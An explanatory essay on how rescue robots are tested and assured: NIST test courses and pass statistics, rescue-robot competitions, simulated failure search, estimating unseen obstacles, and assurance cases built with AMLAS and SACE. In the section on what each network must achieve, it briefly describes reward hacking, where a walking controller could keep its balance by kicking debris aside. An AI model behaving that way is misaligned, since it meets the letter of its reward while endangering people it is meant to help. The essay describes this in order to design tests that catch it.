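NIST started by asking rescuers what they needed, in three workshops between November 2004 and February 2005 for the National Guard and members of twenty Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) task forces. *Statement of Requirements for Urban Search and Rescue Robot Performance Standards* (Messina, Jacoff and colleagues, 2005) reports that the group ranked reconnaissance and primary search highest. To keep the discussion concrete, the rescuers imagined four ways into a building: a 2-inch (5-centimetre) borehole, a 24-inch (61-centimetre) triangular hole, a doorway, and the air. NIST asked them for specific requirements, along with a way to measure each one, a target value and a minimum value.

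NIST then built a test for each requirement. In *Guide for Evaluating, Purchasing, and Training with Response Robots*, Messina, Huang and colleagues describe a buyer who wanted a small robot that people could throw over a wall. NIST built a 2.4-metre wall. After each throw, the operator had to drive the robot round a circle, read hazard labels on a barrel and listen for numbers played inside it. Developers soon had to work out how a robot could survive ten throws in a row. Some redesigned their robots' wheels, and one programmed the robot to keep its orientation in flight.

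The mobility tests include ramps, sand, gravel, gaps, stairs and "stepfields", which are floors made of wooden posts cut to different heights. On the terrain tests, the robot drives at least 150 metres in a figure of eight. Buyers choose from three course widths depending on the mission: 0.6 metres for the inside of a bus or a house, 1.2 metres for a public lobby, and 2.4 metres for open ground. Many courses are made of a cheap board, so developers can build copies and practise at home. The board's surface is about as slippery as dusty concrete.

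To test sensing, the operator looks through the robot's camera at rings with small gaps, like those on an optician's chart, and says where the gaps are. *Standard Test Methods for Response Robots* (Jacoff, 2022) specifies 30 repetitions. Radio tests measure the range of the link with a clear path and with an obstruction. For endurance, *ASTM E3380/E3380M-23* (ASTM International, 2023) requires the robot to run continuously over terrain that other laboratories can reproduce.

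The collection has grown quickly. Occupational Health & Safety's *ASTM Increasing Response Robot Test Methods* (2016) reported that ASTM was doubling a set of 15 tests, partly to measure how reliable autonomous behaviours are. NIST now counts more than 50, for robots on the ground, in the air and in water. The tests measure what a robot can do without prescribing how to build it. By contrast, a general equipment specification, such as the draft for firefighting robots in *消防机器人* (2026) from China's National Fire and Rescue Administration (国家消防救援局), sets requirements for the robot itself.

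### How a trial is scored

The developer chooses an expert operator, who drives the robot from where they can't see or hear it. The score therefore reflects the best that the robot and a skilled person can do together. Robots with some autonomy take the same tests, and the tester also records the percentage of time the operator spends interacting with them. NIST's *Standard Test Methods For Response Robots* requires the developer to keep the robot's configuration the same for the whole set of tests, because a heavier arm, for example, may help with doors but make stairs harder.

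One repetition is one completed task, such as a lap along a 24-metre line and around an obstacle at the end in a speed test. The tester records a fault if the robot gets stuck or breaks down, or if the operator's software fails. The operator may then walk over to the robot, take it back to the start, and spend up to ten minutes repairing it with ordinary tools and no spare parts except things like tape.

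Messina and colleagues include a sample score sheet for an invented robot on a staircase. The robot loses a track on attempt 7, flips over on attempt 13 and loses its camera on attempt 28, but it completes the other 27 attempts and passes. Losing the track would have been a terminal failure in a building that nobody could enter.

NIST's usual aim is to show 80 per cent reliability with 80 per cent confidence. In other words, a robot that really fails one attempt in five should have no more than about a 20 per cent chance of passing. NIST's *Standard Test Methods For Response Robots* (2021) gives the three results that count as a pass, and the last column here follows from the binomial formula:

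| Attempts | Faults allowed | Chance of this result if the robot fails one attempt in five |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10.7% |
| 20 | 1 or fewer | 6.9% |
| 30 | 3 or fewer | 12.3% |

Taken separately, these results are stricter than the stated aim. But the tester may stop at 10 attempts if there have been no faults, and otherwise continues to 20 and then 30, so a poor robot gets three chances to pass. Counting each run only once, its total chance is

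0.107 + 0.029 + 0.059 = 0.195

or just under 20 per cent, which matches the stated confidence almost exactly.

The calculation covers a single trial. Developers may repeat a test as often as they like and keep failed results private, a rule meant to encourage them to try hard tests. Although every repeat has to run to 30 attempts, a robot that fails one attempt in five has about a 52 per cent chance of passing at least one of five trials. The score sheet has a space for the trial number, and anyone using a pass as evidence that a robot is safe to send should check that number.

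### What thirty perfect runs can show

An 80 per cent standard is modest for a rescue, because a robot that gets past each obstacle 80 per cent of the time has only a 33 per cent chance of getting past five in a row.

A perfect score sounds much better, but the number of attempts limits what it can prove. If a robot's true failure rate is f, its chance of succeeding n times in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that 95 per cent confidence cannot exclude is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

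f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a robot crosses an obstacle 30 times without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate, f, is 9.5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. After only 10 attempts without a failure, the limit is 26 per cent. At a failure rate of 9.5 per cent, a robot that has to cross ten such obstacles has a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once.

To show that the rate is below 1 per cent, n has to satisfy

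0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

and the smallest whole number that does so is 299. A single failure along the way raises the requirement to 473 attempts. Most NIST tests take less than an hour for up to 30 repetitions, so 299 could take ten hours. For 20 different tests, that would be about five working weeks instead of a few days.

Even 299 successes apply only to the conditions of the test. Thirty successful climbs of one staircase are strong evidence only about that staircase. If a robot climbs ten different staircases 30 times each without falling, as many as 26 per cent of similar staircases could still make it fall, because the 300 climbs sample only ten staircases. This matters especially for a learned component, because its mistakes often depend on details of the surroundings and recur whenever those details do.

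### What a rehearsed course leaves out

In Uncrewed Systems Technology's *In conversation* (2025), Robin Murphy says that academics often test their robots in an inexpensive replica of the most recent disaster, made of plywood or something similar, and she advises against it. Plywood imitates rubble and slurry poorly, and a copy of the last disaster may prepare a robot for the wrong one. She proposes measuring the basic properties of the places where rescue robots operate, as she does with the slope and turns of a void.

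This criticism applies only partly to NIST's wooden courses. They are deliberately abstract, not copies of a particular disaster, and their graded ramps and stepfields are an attempt to measure basic difficulties one at a time. The complaint about materials is harder to answer, because a wooden post does not crumble, soak up water or roll away when a robot steps on it. *Search and Rescue Robotics*, by Murphy, Tadokoro and colleagues, lists abrasive dust, water and corrosive wet cement among the things that wear robots out. Adam Jacoff, who leads NIST's robot tests, was one of Murphy's co-authors, so the two sides of this argument are not far apart.

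Designers could also use Murphy's approach to create new courses. They could measure slope, turns, width and wetness at many ruins, then combine values not found together at any one site, such as a steep void from one building and the tight turns of another. This would still miss any property nobody thought to measure. For example, deep loose paper was a serious obstacle at the World Trade Center, and a list of slopes and turns would not have included it.

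NIST also counts only faults that a tester can see, such as a robot on its back. If a person detector overlooks a casualty, the test records no fault, because the robot keeps moving and nobody has to repair it. The acuity test does not cover this either, since a human reads the chart. A test of a learned detector needs people or mannequins in known positions and a count of how many it missed. The RoboCup rescue league comes closer to such a test. In a 2017 event described by RoboCup (2021), robots searched a 400-square-metre maze for simulated victims with signs of life.

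The workload figure can also be misleading. An operator may rarely touch the controls because the robot is capable, or because they haven't noticed that it needs help.

Messina and colleagues argue that a robot that cannot complete the relevant tests will probably fail in the field, and that one that can complete them is much more likely to succeed, even in unknown surroundings. The first claim is convincing, because a robot that cannot climb clean wooden stairs is unlikely to climb broken ones. Supporting the second claim would require records of how tested robots later performed in disasters, which the guide does not provide.

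Waiting for better tests also has a downside, because it delays the use of robots. Murphy advises that "at some point, you've just got to start using them." She complains that after the attacks of September 2001 people wanted standards before they would adopt ground robots, and that the work on standards is still unfinished.

### Heat, mud and smoke in Guangzhou

The final of China's 2026 National Safety Emergency Rescue Robot Competition took place in Guangzhou on 23 October. People's Daily Online's *Robotics competition drives emergency response innovation in S China's Guangzhou* (2026) reports that 29 teams competed in two categories, high-rise fires and natural disasters. The competition had seven practical events covering search, transport and rescue, according to 天极网's *便携储能从户外走向救援现场* (2026), an article promoting the contest's power-supply sponsor.

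The trials tested real machines under physical stress. A robot dog entered a container heated to around 140°C. Four-legged robots carried loads over mud and debris, and another robot carried a load up and down stairs. Robots looked for trapped people in thick smoke and for signs of life in a mock home. Demolition robots moved through narrow pipes and cut through a concrete slab, and a drone simulated fighting a fire in a tall building.

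People directed the robots from a safe distance. The published account does not separate learned functions from programmed ones, so a success in the smoke could be due to a good detector, a good thermal camera or an alert operator. The event showed that some robots could do these jobs at least once, but the account gives no scores, failure counts or numbers of attempts, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. Team members also changed a robot's cutting tool by hand so that it could break through the slab, which they could not have done at Pike River or inside a reactor.

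The heat trial reached 140°C, well below the 300 to 1,100°C that Global Times' *China’s first 1,000°C-resistant firefighting robot dog completes real-world testing* (2026) gives for a fully developed indoor fire. A pass is therefore evidence about performance at the edge of a fire or after it, and the stated operating envelope should be no wider than that.

### Surprises that testers plan

The simplest way to test for novelty is to withhold some types of obstacle from the developers. The Subterranean Challenge was a weaker test because it withheld only the layout and announced the types of object to find. For a stricter test, organisers would sort obstacles into types, publish most of them, keep the rest secret until the robot arrived, and score only the first attempt at each secret type. Even with a perfect score on ten secret types, the failure rate on others like them could be as high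 as 26 per cent, for the same reason as with the ten staircases. Repeating each type 30 times would not lower that limit.

Withholding matters for learned detectors too, as the drop in recall on Venkat and Anjali's separate recordings suggested.

A contest in Beijing on 16 August 2026 used a milder form of surprise. Humanoid robots had 30 minutes to identify two hazardous substances, close three valves and put out a fire. The teams knew the tasks, but the organisers placed the substances and chose the valves at random. Rain and changing light at the venue, a working fire brigade, added difficulties that the organisers had not created. Global Times' *23 humanoid robot teams compete in rescue missions at 2nd WHRG* (2026) reports that three of that day's 12 teams finished. One team had programmed its robot to try the extinguisher up to three times and stop if it saw white smoke. The article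 does not specify how much people controlled the robots, so the result cannot be blamed on learned components alone.

A second method is to combine stresses. NIST mostly changes one condition at a time, such as light or wetness, because that makes a failure easier to explain. But NIST's *Standard Test Methods for Response Robots* (2022) also includes some combined tests, in which a robot must reach and handle objects while standing on a stepfield.

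Eight conditions that can each be on or off, including darkness, water, dust and a lost radio link, make 256 combinations. Thirty attempts at each would take 7,680 runs. Engineers can instead test every pair of conditions, using six well-chosen courses that together include all four on-and-off combinations of each pair. These tests would reveal a robot's failure in dust on a slope, but could miss a failure that occurs only when dust, a slope and water are all present.

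Combined tests also reveal which parts the designers overlooked. Engineers in Suzhou wrapped a robot dog in a fireproof coat adapted from rocket insulation. In its first fire test, the coat protected the body, but the robot came out with all four rubber feet burning. Testing the fabric alone would not have exposed this problem. The team then changed the rubber.

Conditions should also change during a run. A tester can close the route behind the robot, cut its radio link halfway up a staircase, flood a passage, or let a slab tilt, then measure how long the robot takes to detect the change, whether its fallback behaviour still suits the new conditions, and how much human help it needs. A static course would not have revealed the weakness in the fallback behaviour that stranded one of CERBERUS's robots in the Subterranean Challenge final.

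The latest evidence on how robots with learned controllers handle such changes is encouraging but limited. At the Robot Warrior Challenge in Beijing in October 2026, 29 teams faced unstable debris, slippery ramps and swinging pendulums, and the judges separated remotely driven robots from autonomous ones. Libero's *Robot tra macerie e missioni impossibili* (2026) reports that robots used reinforcement learning to help decide where to put their feet, and that some, including the humanoid Tiangong 3.0, got around sudden collapses without remote help. The article doesn't give the number of attempts or falls, so readers can't calculate a reliability figure from it. It also reports that some motors overheated under heavy loads and that batteries limited working time.

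Outdoor trials can expose robots to unplanned weather. On 26 October 2026, rain began soon after robots had started climbing a 3.8-kilometre path with more than 3,100 stone steps on Mount Tai, in eastern China. A team from Shandong University had previously tested only in a laboratory. One company's robot finished in about 58 minutes with roughly 80 per cent of its charge left, according to 聯合新聞網's *影／陸機器人登泰山大賽開跑 四足機械狗1小時衝破3100級石階*. The article names several finishers but does not report how many robots fell or failed to finish, so it does not show how reliably the robots climbed in the rain.

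### Searching for failures in simulation

Physical tests are too slow to find rare failures by chance. If a robot fails once in 10,000 runs, a tester needs about 30,000 random runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it happen even once. A simulator can search more efficiently. Let ξ stand for all the settings of one simulated run, such as slope, friction and lighting, and let m(ξ) be the robot's margin of safety, for example how close it came to tipping over. The software looks for

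the ξ that makes m(ξ) smallest

among settings that could plausibly occur. It runs a batch of simulations, keeps the ones in which the robot came closest to failing, makes small changes to their settings, and repeats. Near misses guide the search towards failures.

The share of runs that fail in such a search is not the robot's failure rate, because the software has deliberately concentrated on difficult conditions. To correct for this, the tester weights each failure by how common its conditions really are:

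failure rate ≈ (1/N) · Σ p(ξ)/q(ξ), summed over the runs that failed

Here N is the total number of runs, p(ξ) is how often those settings occur in reality, and q(ξ) is how often the search chose them. Suppose the search puts a deep puddle in half of its runs, although only one real route in 100 has one. The robot falls in 40 per cent of the puddle runs and in none of the others. It therefore fails in 20 per cent of the simulations, but each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimated real failure rate is 0.4 per cent.

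For rubble, nobody knows p(ξ) well, so the list of failures is usually more useful than the estimated failure rate. Engineers should recreate the worst failures physically, since some will come from errors in the simulator, like the sloping stairs in Miki's training. A search also cannot find hazards that the simulator cannot represent, such as a slab tipping when every simulated slab is fixed in place.

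### Testers from outside

Developers and the people who built their simulator tend to test for problems they have already thought of. Independent testers think of different ones. For example, a firefighter may think of a wet mattress, and a structural engineer of a floor that holds for the first few steps and then gives way. These testers could design a course that the developers never see, using photographs or measurements from real sites to set limits that keep the obstacles plausible.

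Testers also have incentives, since a course that no robot can complete can look like a success for its designer. They should therefore write down beforehand why each obstacle is included, what would count as a failure, and when they would stop the run. They should also report the obstacles that caused no trouble. If the developer pays for the test, the contract should prevent the developer from dropping obstacles after seeing the results.

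### Estimating how much is still unseen

After a series of tests, engineers will want to know how many kinds of obstacle they have yet to meet. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this during his wartime codebreaking work, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate uses only the types that have appeared exactly once:

chance that the next encounter is of an unseen type ≈ n₁/N

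The estimate is n₁/N, where N is the number of encounters recorded and n₁ is the number of types seen only once. For example, if robots have recorded 50 encounters with obstacles in realistic ruins, and 8 of them were with types seen only once, about 16 per cent (8/50) of further encounters should be with unseen types.

If one of the 50 encounters is removed at random, its type will be missing from the other 49 only if it is one of those 8, which happens 16 per cent of the time. The next encounter should have about the same chance of being a new type.

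A robot that meets ten obstacles on a mission would then have about an 83 per cent chance of meeting at least one unseen type. This can dominate the risk. Suppose the robot fails on 1 per cent of familiar obstacles and 30 per cent of unfamiliar ones. Its overall failure rate per obstacle is

0.84 × 1% + 0.16 × 30% ≈ 5.6%

and about 85 per cent of the failures come from unfamiliar types. Engineers who made the robot perfect on everything familiar would lower the rate only to 4.8 per cent.

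Fifty encounters give only a rough estimate. If another five types appeared exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95 per cent range from roughly zero to 32 per cent. The estimate also depends on how finely the testers divide obstacles into types. If they record "loose material" as one type, it may appear a dozen times, whereas wet plaster, shredded paper and broken tiles might each appear once. They should settle the categories before testing, preferably by grouping obstacles that require the same response from the robot.

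The encounters must also come from sites where obstacles weren't deliberately repeated. On a standard course, a robot may meet the same five obstacles 30 times each. No type appears only once, so the formula gives a zero chance of meeting a new type. That is correct for another lap of the same course, but it doesn't apply to a collapsed building.

### When the next site is different

The estimate assumes that the next encounter comes from the same mix of obstacles as the recorded ones. That assumption can easily fail in a disaster. The World Trade Center rubble had few of the large concrete blocks found in an ordinary collapse, so an estimate based on ordinary collapses would have been unreliable there. An aftershock or a flood can also change the mix at a single site between runs.

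Obstacles also come in clusters. A building with one hanging cable probably has dozens, so ten encounters there are not ten independent samples. Testers can partly allow for this by leaving out one whole site at a time and counting the encounters there with types found at no other site. Suppose the 50 encounters came from five sites, and that, besides the 8 types seen once, three types appeared two, two and three times, each at a single site. Then 15 of the 50 encounters were with types found at only one site, and the estimate for a new site rises from 16 to 30 per cent. Five sites is still a very small sample, and a sixth may be unlike any of them.

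The log may also leave out the worst obstacles. A robot that gets stuck two metres into a void never records what lies at ten metres. Rescuers also send robots where people, dogs and search cameras could not reach, and these places are likely to be harder than those where recordings were easy to make. So 16 per cent is better treated as a low-end guess for a new disaster than as a forecast.

### A surprise works only once

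Once developers have seen a new obstacle, they can practise on it and, for a learned component, add it to the training data. The organisers of the Robot Warrior Challenge gave teams a platform called BotWorld with 14 simulations to train on before a contest of 14 trials, according to Таралеж's *Роботи ще спасяват хора при земетресения, наводнения и пожари*. This probably made the robots better and the event safer, but it also makes a good result weaker evidence of how those robots would handle a kind of trial outside the 14.

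NIST accepts the same trade-off by relying heavily on competitions to refine its courses, so many developers encounter a test long before it becomes a standard. This practice leads to sturdier robots, as the throwing test did, and a wheel that survives a fall from a practice wall should also survive one from a real wall. But a learned controller may learn something specific to the course, such as the spacing of the posts in a stepfield.

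Repeated use of a hidden course can make its results misleading, even if the developers never see the course. Suppose a company submits 20 versions of a controller, each with a true failure rate of one in five, and learns only the scores. There is about a 60 per cent chance that at least one version will fail no more than twice in 30 attempts. The company could choose that version in good faith and advertise a reliability of 93 per cent. Testing it on a new course would expose the mistake, and limiting the number of submissions would make the mistake less likely.

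Testers could use each new obstacle for one scored attempt per robot, then publish it for everyone to practise on. They would report first attempts separately from later ones. This would need a steady supply of new obstacles. The best source is probably rescuers returning from disasters, who could photograph and measure whatever stopped a robot or nearly did.

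## Building an assurance case for a robot sent into a collapsed building

An assurance case is a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. It contains that claim, the evidence for it, and the reasoning that connects the two. Test results alone cannot settle whether a robot should enter a particular collapsed building, so the reasoning has to explain how results such as 30 climbs of a wooden staircase, or a first attempt at a secret obstacle, apply to that building. Putting the reasoning in writing lets other people look for gaps in it.

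### Claims, evidence and reasons for doubt

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), of the British safety consultancy Adelard, wrote a set of templates for autonomous systems with learned components. An engineer starts with a broad claim, such as "the robot is adequately safe", and divides it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly. Every division needs a justification, called a side claim. If an engineer argues that a robot is safe because its legs, camera and radio all work, the engineer also has to show that no new danger arises when they work together.

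The templates also include "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt the argument. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support it. Suppose the claim is that a detector finds 90 per cent of casualties. A video in which it misses most of them would rebut the claim. Discovering that everyone in the test images was standing up would undercut it, because the detector might still be good but the tests would no longer show it.

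Defeaters partly address published criticisms of assurance cases. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists confirmation bias and poor handling of uncertainty among them. An engineer who sets out to show that a robot is safe will tend to notice the evidence that supports that claim, so Bloomfield and colleagues suggest writing a counter-case that tries to refute it. They offer less on uncertainty, and describe how to calculate how much each doubt should lower confidence as a research topic. Engineers often simply judge that a doubt no longer matters.

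### The York methods

Researchers at the University of York have developed one method for assuring learned components and another for whole machines. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work on a learned component into six stages. Engineers decide what the component must do for the whole system to be safe, turn that into measurable requirements, and prepare the data. They then train the component, verify it on data the developers have not used, and install it in the machine. At each stage they fill in part of a standard safety argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, reports that the process produced 34 pieces of safety evidence. That is a lot of work for a team as small as the one that took snake robots to Venezuela.

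*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out the method for whole machines. It splits the top-level safety claim into two parts. Engineers must show that the system is safe inside its defined operating context, and that it remains safe enough if it ends up outside. The second part matters a great deal in rubble, where a robot can leave its operating context by turning a corner.

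*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) explains how the methods fit together. By then, AMLAS had been used more widely than SACE, including on a satellite system that detects wildfires. McDermid and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is not precise about how much evidence is enough, so an engineer who follows every stage may still have to decide whether 40 trials are sufficient.

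### A simulated vehicle that passed, then failed

AMLAS deals mainly with networks trained on labelled examples, whereas walking controllers usually learn by trial and error in a simulator. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to this kind of learning. Because there is no fixed set of training data to inspect, the developers write a training plan and a test plan, and an independent team writes a verification plan that the developers don't see. The simulator has to meet the standards AMLAS sets for data, so it must be accurate, match the real sensors and cover the full range of conditions.

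The example is a simulated wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal in a space with one obstacle and several unsafe zones. The requirements were to reach the goal in at least 60 per cent of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and collide in no more than 10 per cent of missions.

| | Developers' tests | Independent random tests | Independent tests starting near the obstacle |
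|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,000 | 500 | 250 |
| Reached the goal | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Collisions | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed both sets of random tests but missed two of its three requirements when it started close to the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise revising the plans. A rescue service should want the same kind of test, with the robot starting in awkward positions that random trials rarely produce.

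The example also shows how easily a case can overstate its evidence. After 1,000 runs, a score of 60.2 per cent is compatible with a true success rate of about 57 per cent, so the developers had not shown that the vehicle met the 60 per cent requirement. Chance could also explain the drop to 57.6 per cent. An average of 15.9 time steps doesn't show that the vehicle stayed below 20 on every mission.

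The team also checked a mathematical model of the vehicle against its requirements. As printed, the formula for success contains the code for a collision, so it requires the vehicle to hit the obstacle in at least 60 per cent of missions. The reported results make sense only if the codes for success and collision are swapped, so this is probably a slip in the paper. It is still a reason to have someone else check the formulas, because the software does not check whether a formula states the intended requirement.

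### An invented robot and its envelope

Suppose a fire service owns a 50-kilogram four-legged robot. One neural network controls its legs, and another detects people in colour and thermal images. Conventional software plans the route, checks commands and responds to faults. A human supervisor chooses which void to search, watches the video, reviews detections and can steer while the radio works. The robot trails a recovery line strong enough to drag it out.

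The top claim is that this robot, with this version of its software and a trained crew, is acceptably safe to search voids in collapsed concrete buildings within its operating envelope. SACE leaves "sufficiently safe" to be defined separately. Here the service requires the robot to complete at least 70 per cent of its searches and to block the void in no more than 10 per cent. The service should set these figures before anyone sees the test results.

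The operating envelope is the list of conditions under which the claim is meant to hold:

| Limit | Reason | How the crew can check |
|---|---|---|
| No flammable gas | The motors can spark | Gas meter at the opening and on the robot |
| At least 80 centimetres wide and high | The robot needs room to turn round | Tape measure and pole camera, for the first few metres |
| At most 10 metres deep, with one right-angle bend | The crew must be able to pull the robot out | Distance and direction travelled |
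| Dust thin enough to read a test card at 3 metres | Thick dust lowers the detector's recall | Test card on a pole |
| Debris that can support the moving robot | A slab could tip or break | An engineer's judgement from outside |
| Nobody beneath the route | Falling debris could crush them | No reliable check |

The limit of one bend follows from the friction formula for cables at Fukushima. Dragging a disabled robot of this weight over concrete might take 300 newtons. With the same friction figure as before, one right-angle bend raises the pull to about 660 newtons, which three people could manage. A second bend raises it to more than 1,400 newtons, so the crew would need a winch, which could also pull down whatever the line was rubbing against.

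The last limit is impossible to guarantee, because the robot's job is to find out where people are. The service has to replace it with a weaker one, such as requiring the route planner to avoid any slab that spans a gap large enough to hold a person. The service should acknowledge in the case that this reduces the danger without removing it.

### Hazards, and what each network must achieve

McDermid and colleagues recommend identifying hazards scenario by scenario, because the surroundings are too complex for a single general list. They also separate errors in a robot's picture of its surroundings from decisions that would be dangerous even if the picture were perfect. Either kind of error can cause debris to fall on a casualty, but better sensors would help only with the first. For example, the robot may mistake plasterboard for concrete and fall through it, or it may map a loose slab correctly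 and still cross it because that is the shortest route.

The service's list would also include a robot that gets stuck in the only entrance, rescuers who enter an unstable void to retrieve it, and a crew that leaves because the detector found nobody. The analysis also covers the supervisor. AMLAS advises engineers to consider automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

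Choosing the wrong measure can make a requirement useless. One of the AMLAS examples requires a component to identify any person in a defined area "with an accuracy of at least 0.93". If only one frame in 100 from a void contains a person, a detector that never reports anyone is 99 per cent accurate. The service should instead require recall of at least 80 per cent for casualties who are lying down or partly covered, in the thickest dust the operating envelope allows.

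The assurance case should also measure detection per casualty rather than per frame. In another AMLAS example, a pedestrian detector is right 80 per cent of the time, and the car uses the majority result from several frames. If the errors were independent, the majority of five frames would be right 94 per cent of the time. But a robot's errors in a collapsed building would not be independent, because a layer of dust that hides a hand in one frame will also hide it in the next four.

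The walking controller should have to meet a requirement that was not part of its training reward. Imrie and colleagues warn of reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward through behaviour nobody wanted. The usual training reward does not account for what happens to the debris, so testers could fit motion sensors to loose blocks and limit how far the robot may shift them. A controller that keeps its balance by kicking blocks aside would then fail the test, even if it rarely fell.

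### From test results to a trained crew

Outside testers now send the robot on 40 trips through ten practice ruins. It completes the search on 28 trips, blocks the void on four and turns back on eight. Its completion rate of 70 per cent and blocking rate of 10 per cent exactly meet the requirements. Allowing for chance, the true rates could be as poor as 56 and 21 per cent, and perhaps worse, because the trips covered only ten ruins.

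| Claim | Main evidence | A strong reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The robot can walk through such voids | 40 trips through practice ruins | Real debris may be looser |
| The detector finds 80% of casualties | Mannequins in dust and awkward poses | A real casualty may be colder and dustier |
| The monitor notices when the robot leaves its envelope | Tests with added dust, water and gas | It cannot sense a weak slab |
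| The robot can get out after a fault | Faults introduced along the route | The route may close behind it |
| The crew uses the results correctly | Exercises with hidden casualties | Tired people may perform worse |
| This void lies inside the envelope | On-site checks and staged entry | Nobody has seen the far end |

For run-time monitoring, the Adelard templates suggest separate guards for the environment, the health of the system and its behaviour. On this robot, they could monitor gas and dust levels, motor and camera faults, and differences between commanded and actual movement. The dust sensor should be separate from the camera, so that dust doesn't blind both the detector and its monitor.

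AMLAS gives the example of a car that hands control to its driver when the light becomes too poor for its pedestrian detector. The rescue robot can't depend on a handover, because it may have lost its radio link. It could wait briefly, retrace its route, look for another if that failed, and finally lie flat against a wall so that a search camera could still get past. The crew would pull the line only after that. Testers need to try each fallback with the route open and with it blocked.

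Training should have supervisors practice refusing to use the robot. In one exercise, the void could be slightly too dusty for the robot while a colleague playing the commander presses for an answer. In another, the detector could miss a mannequin, and the supervisor would have to explain why a search that found nobody doesn't prove the void is empty.

The case also needs updating after every deployment. The crew should record the widths, slopes, dust and slipping the robot met, and every unexpected event the robot or supervisor encountered. If engineers retrain the detector on the new pictures, the old recall figure no longer applies to it. AMLAS requires them to repeat the deployment stage for each update. SACE doesn't cover safety management once a machine is in use, so the fire service has to organise that itself. It could ban software changes during a response unless the crew has found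 a dangerous fault.

### The weakest step

Every claim about the robot's performance assumes that the void it enters lies within its operating envelope, which nobody can establish before the disaster. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that safety cases work when a system operates in surroundings similar to those its designers considered. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes SACE as a method for "complex but known design domains", but much of a newly collapsed building is unknown.

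Making the envelope broader or narrower still leaves room for doubt. An envelope that covers any collapsed building certainly includes the void, but 40 trips through ten ruins can't support such a broad claim. If it covers only voids very like the practice ruins, the test results are more convincing, but the crew will struggle to show that they apply to the void. *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* acknowledges that a complete definition for an open environment "could be an intractable task" and proposes a more targeted, iterative approach.

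*Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* (2022) argues that rigorous assurance cases could allow robots to explore largely unknown surroundings safely. It also calls for software that helps search for defeaters, which are reasons the safety argument might fail. The argument seems plausible for hazards the robot can sense in time. For example, the robot can turn back if dust rises towards the limit, but it can't avoid a weak slab in time if the first sign of weakness is that the slab moves under it.

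On-site checks can still remove some of the doubt. The crew measures gas and dust at the opening, and an engineer examines the slabs. Someone can also hold a warm, dust-covered dummy just inside to see whether the detector finds it. The robot then goes in two metres and stops while the crew compares the slope, the width and how much the robot slips with conditions in the practice ruins. It repeats this every two metres. If there is an aftershock, the crew starts the checks again from the beginning. Staged entry is still risky because the robot can jam even in the first two metres.

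Before sending the robot further, the supervisor should tell the commander plainly what is still uncertain. The supervisor might say, "We have checked four metres. We can't see past the bend, and the slab there may not hold the robot. If the slab falls, it could hurt anyone underneath." This is more useful than a general confidence score because the commander can ask the engineer about the slab.

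### Whether to send it

Suppose someone is trapped in the void. A completed search raises the person's chance of survival by 10 percentage points, and a robot that blocks the void lowers it by 20. If the robot turns back without doing either, the chance stays the same. With c as the chance of completing the search and b as the chance of blocking the void, the expected change in points is

10c − 20b

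Sending the robot makes sense only when its chance of finishing, c, is more than twice its chance of blocking the way, b. In a void like the practice ruins, c is 70 per cent and b is 10 per cent, so the net change is 7 − 2 = 5 points. In a worse void, where c is 45 per cent and b is 35 per cent, it is 4.5 − 7 = −2.5 points.

Uncertainty about the test results doesn't change the decision here. At the pessimistic figures of 56 and 21 per cent, the robot still adds 1.4 points. What could change it is the kind of void. If p is the chance that this one resembles the practice ruins and the alternative is the worse void, the expected change is

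5p − 2.5(1 − p)

which is positive when p is above one-third. The commander doesn't need to be sure that the void is inside the envelope, but does need some reason to think it is reasonably likely.

A crew can use the same figures to decide whether a check is worth the delay. Suppose p is 50 per cent, so that sending the robot at once adds 1.25 points on average. Suppose also that a staged check passes 90 per cent of good voids and 30 per cent of bad ones, and that the crew sends the robot further only if the void passes. The average gain rises to about 1.9 points, ignoring any harm during the check. If the person's chance of survival falls by two points an hour, a check that takes less than about 19 minutes is worth doing.

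These sums assume a reliable detector, because a completed search helps only if it finds the person. Suppose finding them adds 15 points, while missing them subtracts 10 because the crew moves elsewhere. With a recall of 80 per cent, a completed search adds 12 − 2 = 10 points, as above. With a recall of 40 per cent, it adds nothing on average. The robot would then subtract two points even in a good void, since it could still block the way. The commander therefore has to check the conditions for the detector as well as the legs.

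These numbers are invented, and no commander will have exact ones, but the calculation can still show which disagreements matter. Two officers who disagree about whether the risk of blocking is 10 or 15 per cent would both send the robot if they expect it to complete 70 per cent of its searches.

### Waiting for evidence, and acting without it

Demanding full evidence before using the robot can lead to deaths. If the robot adds five percentage points, leaving it out of 100 such searches means about five more deaths. Practice ruins are also imperfect, so some evidence can come only from real disasters. The National Academies point out that tolerable risk depends on context and on how new a technology is, and that the Wright brothers accepted more risk than airline passengers do now.

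The Wright brothers were risking their own lives, though. A person trapped under a slab hasn't agreed to take part in an experiment and may be unable to answer if asked. Every disaster is also urgent, so if urgency excused using an untested robot, nobody would ever have to test one. If a bad robot lowered a victim's chance of survival by 2.5 percentage points per search, 100 searches would lead to two or three extra deaths, and people would probably blame the earthquake for them.

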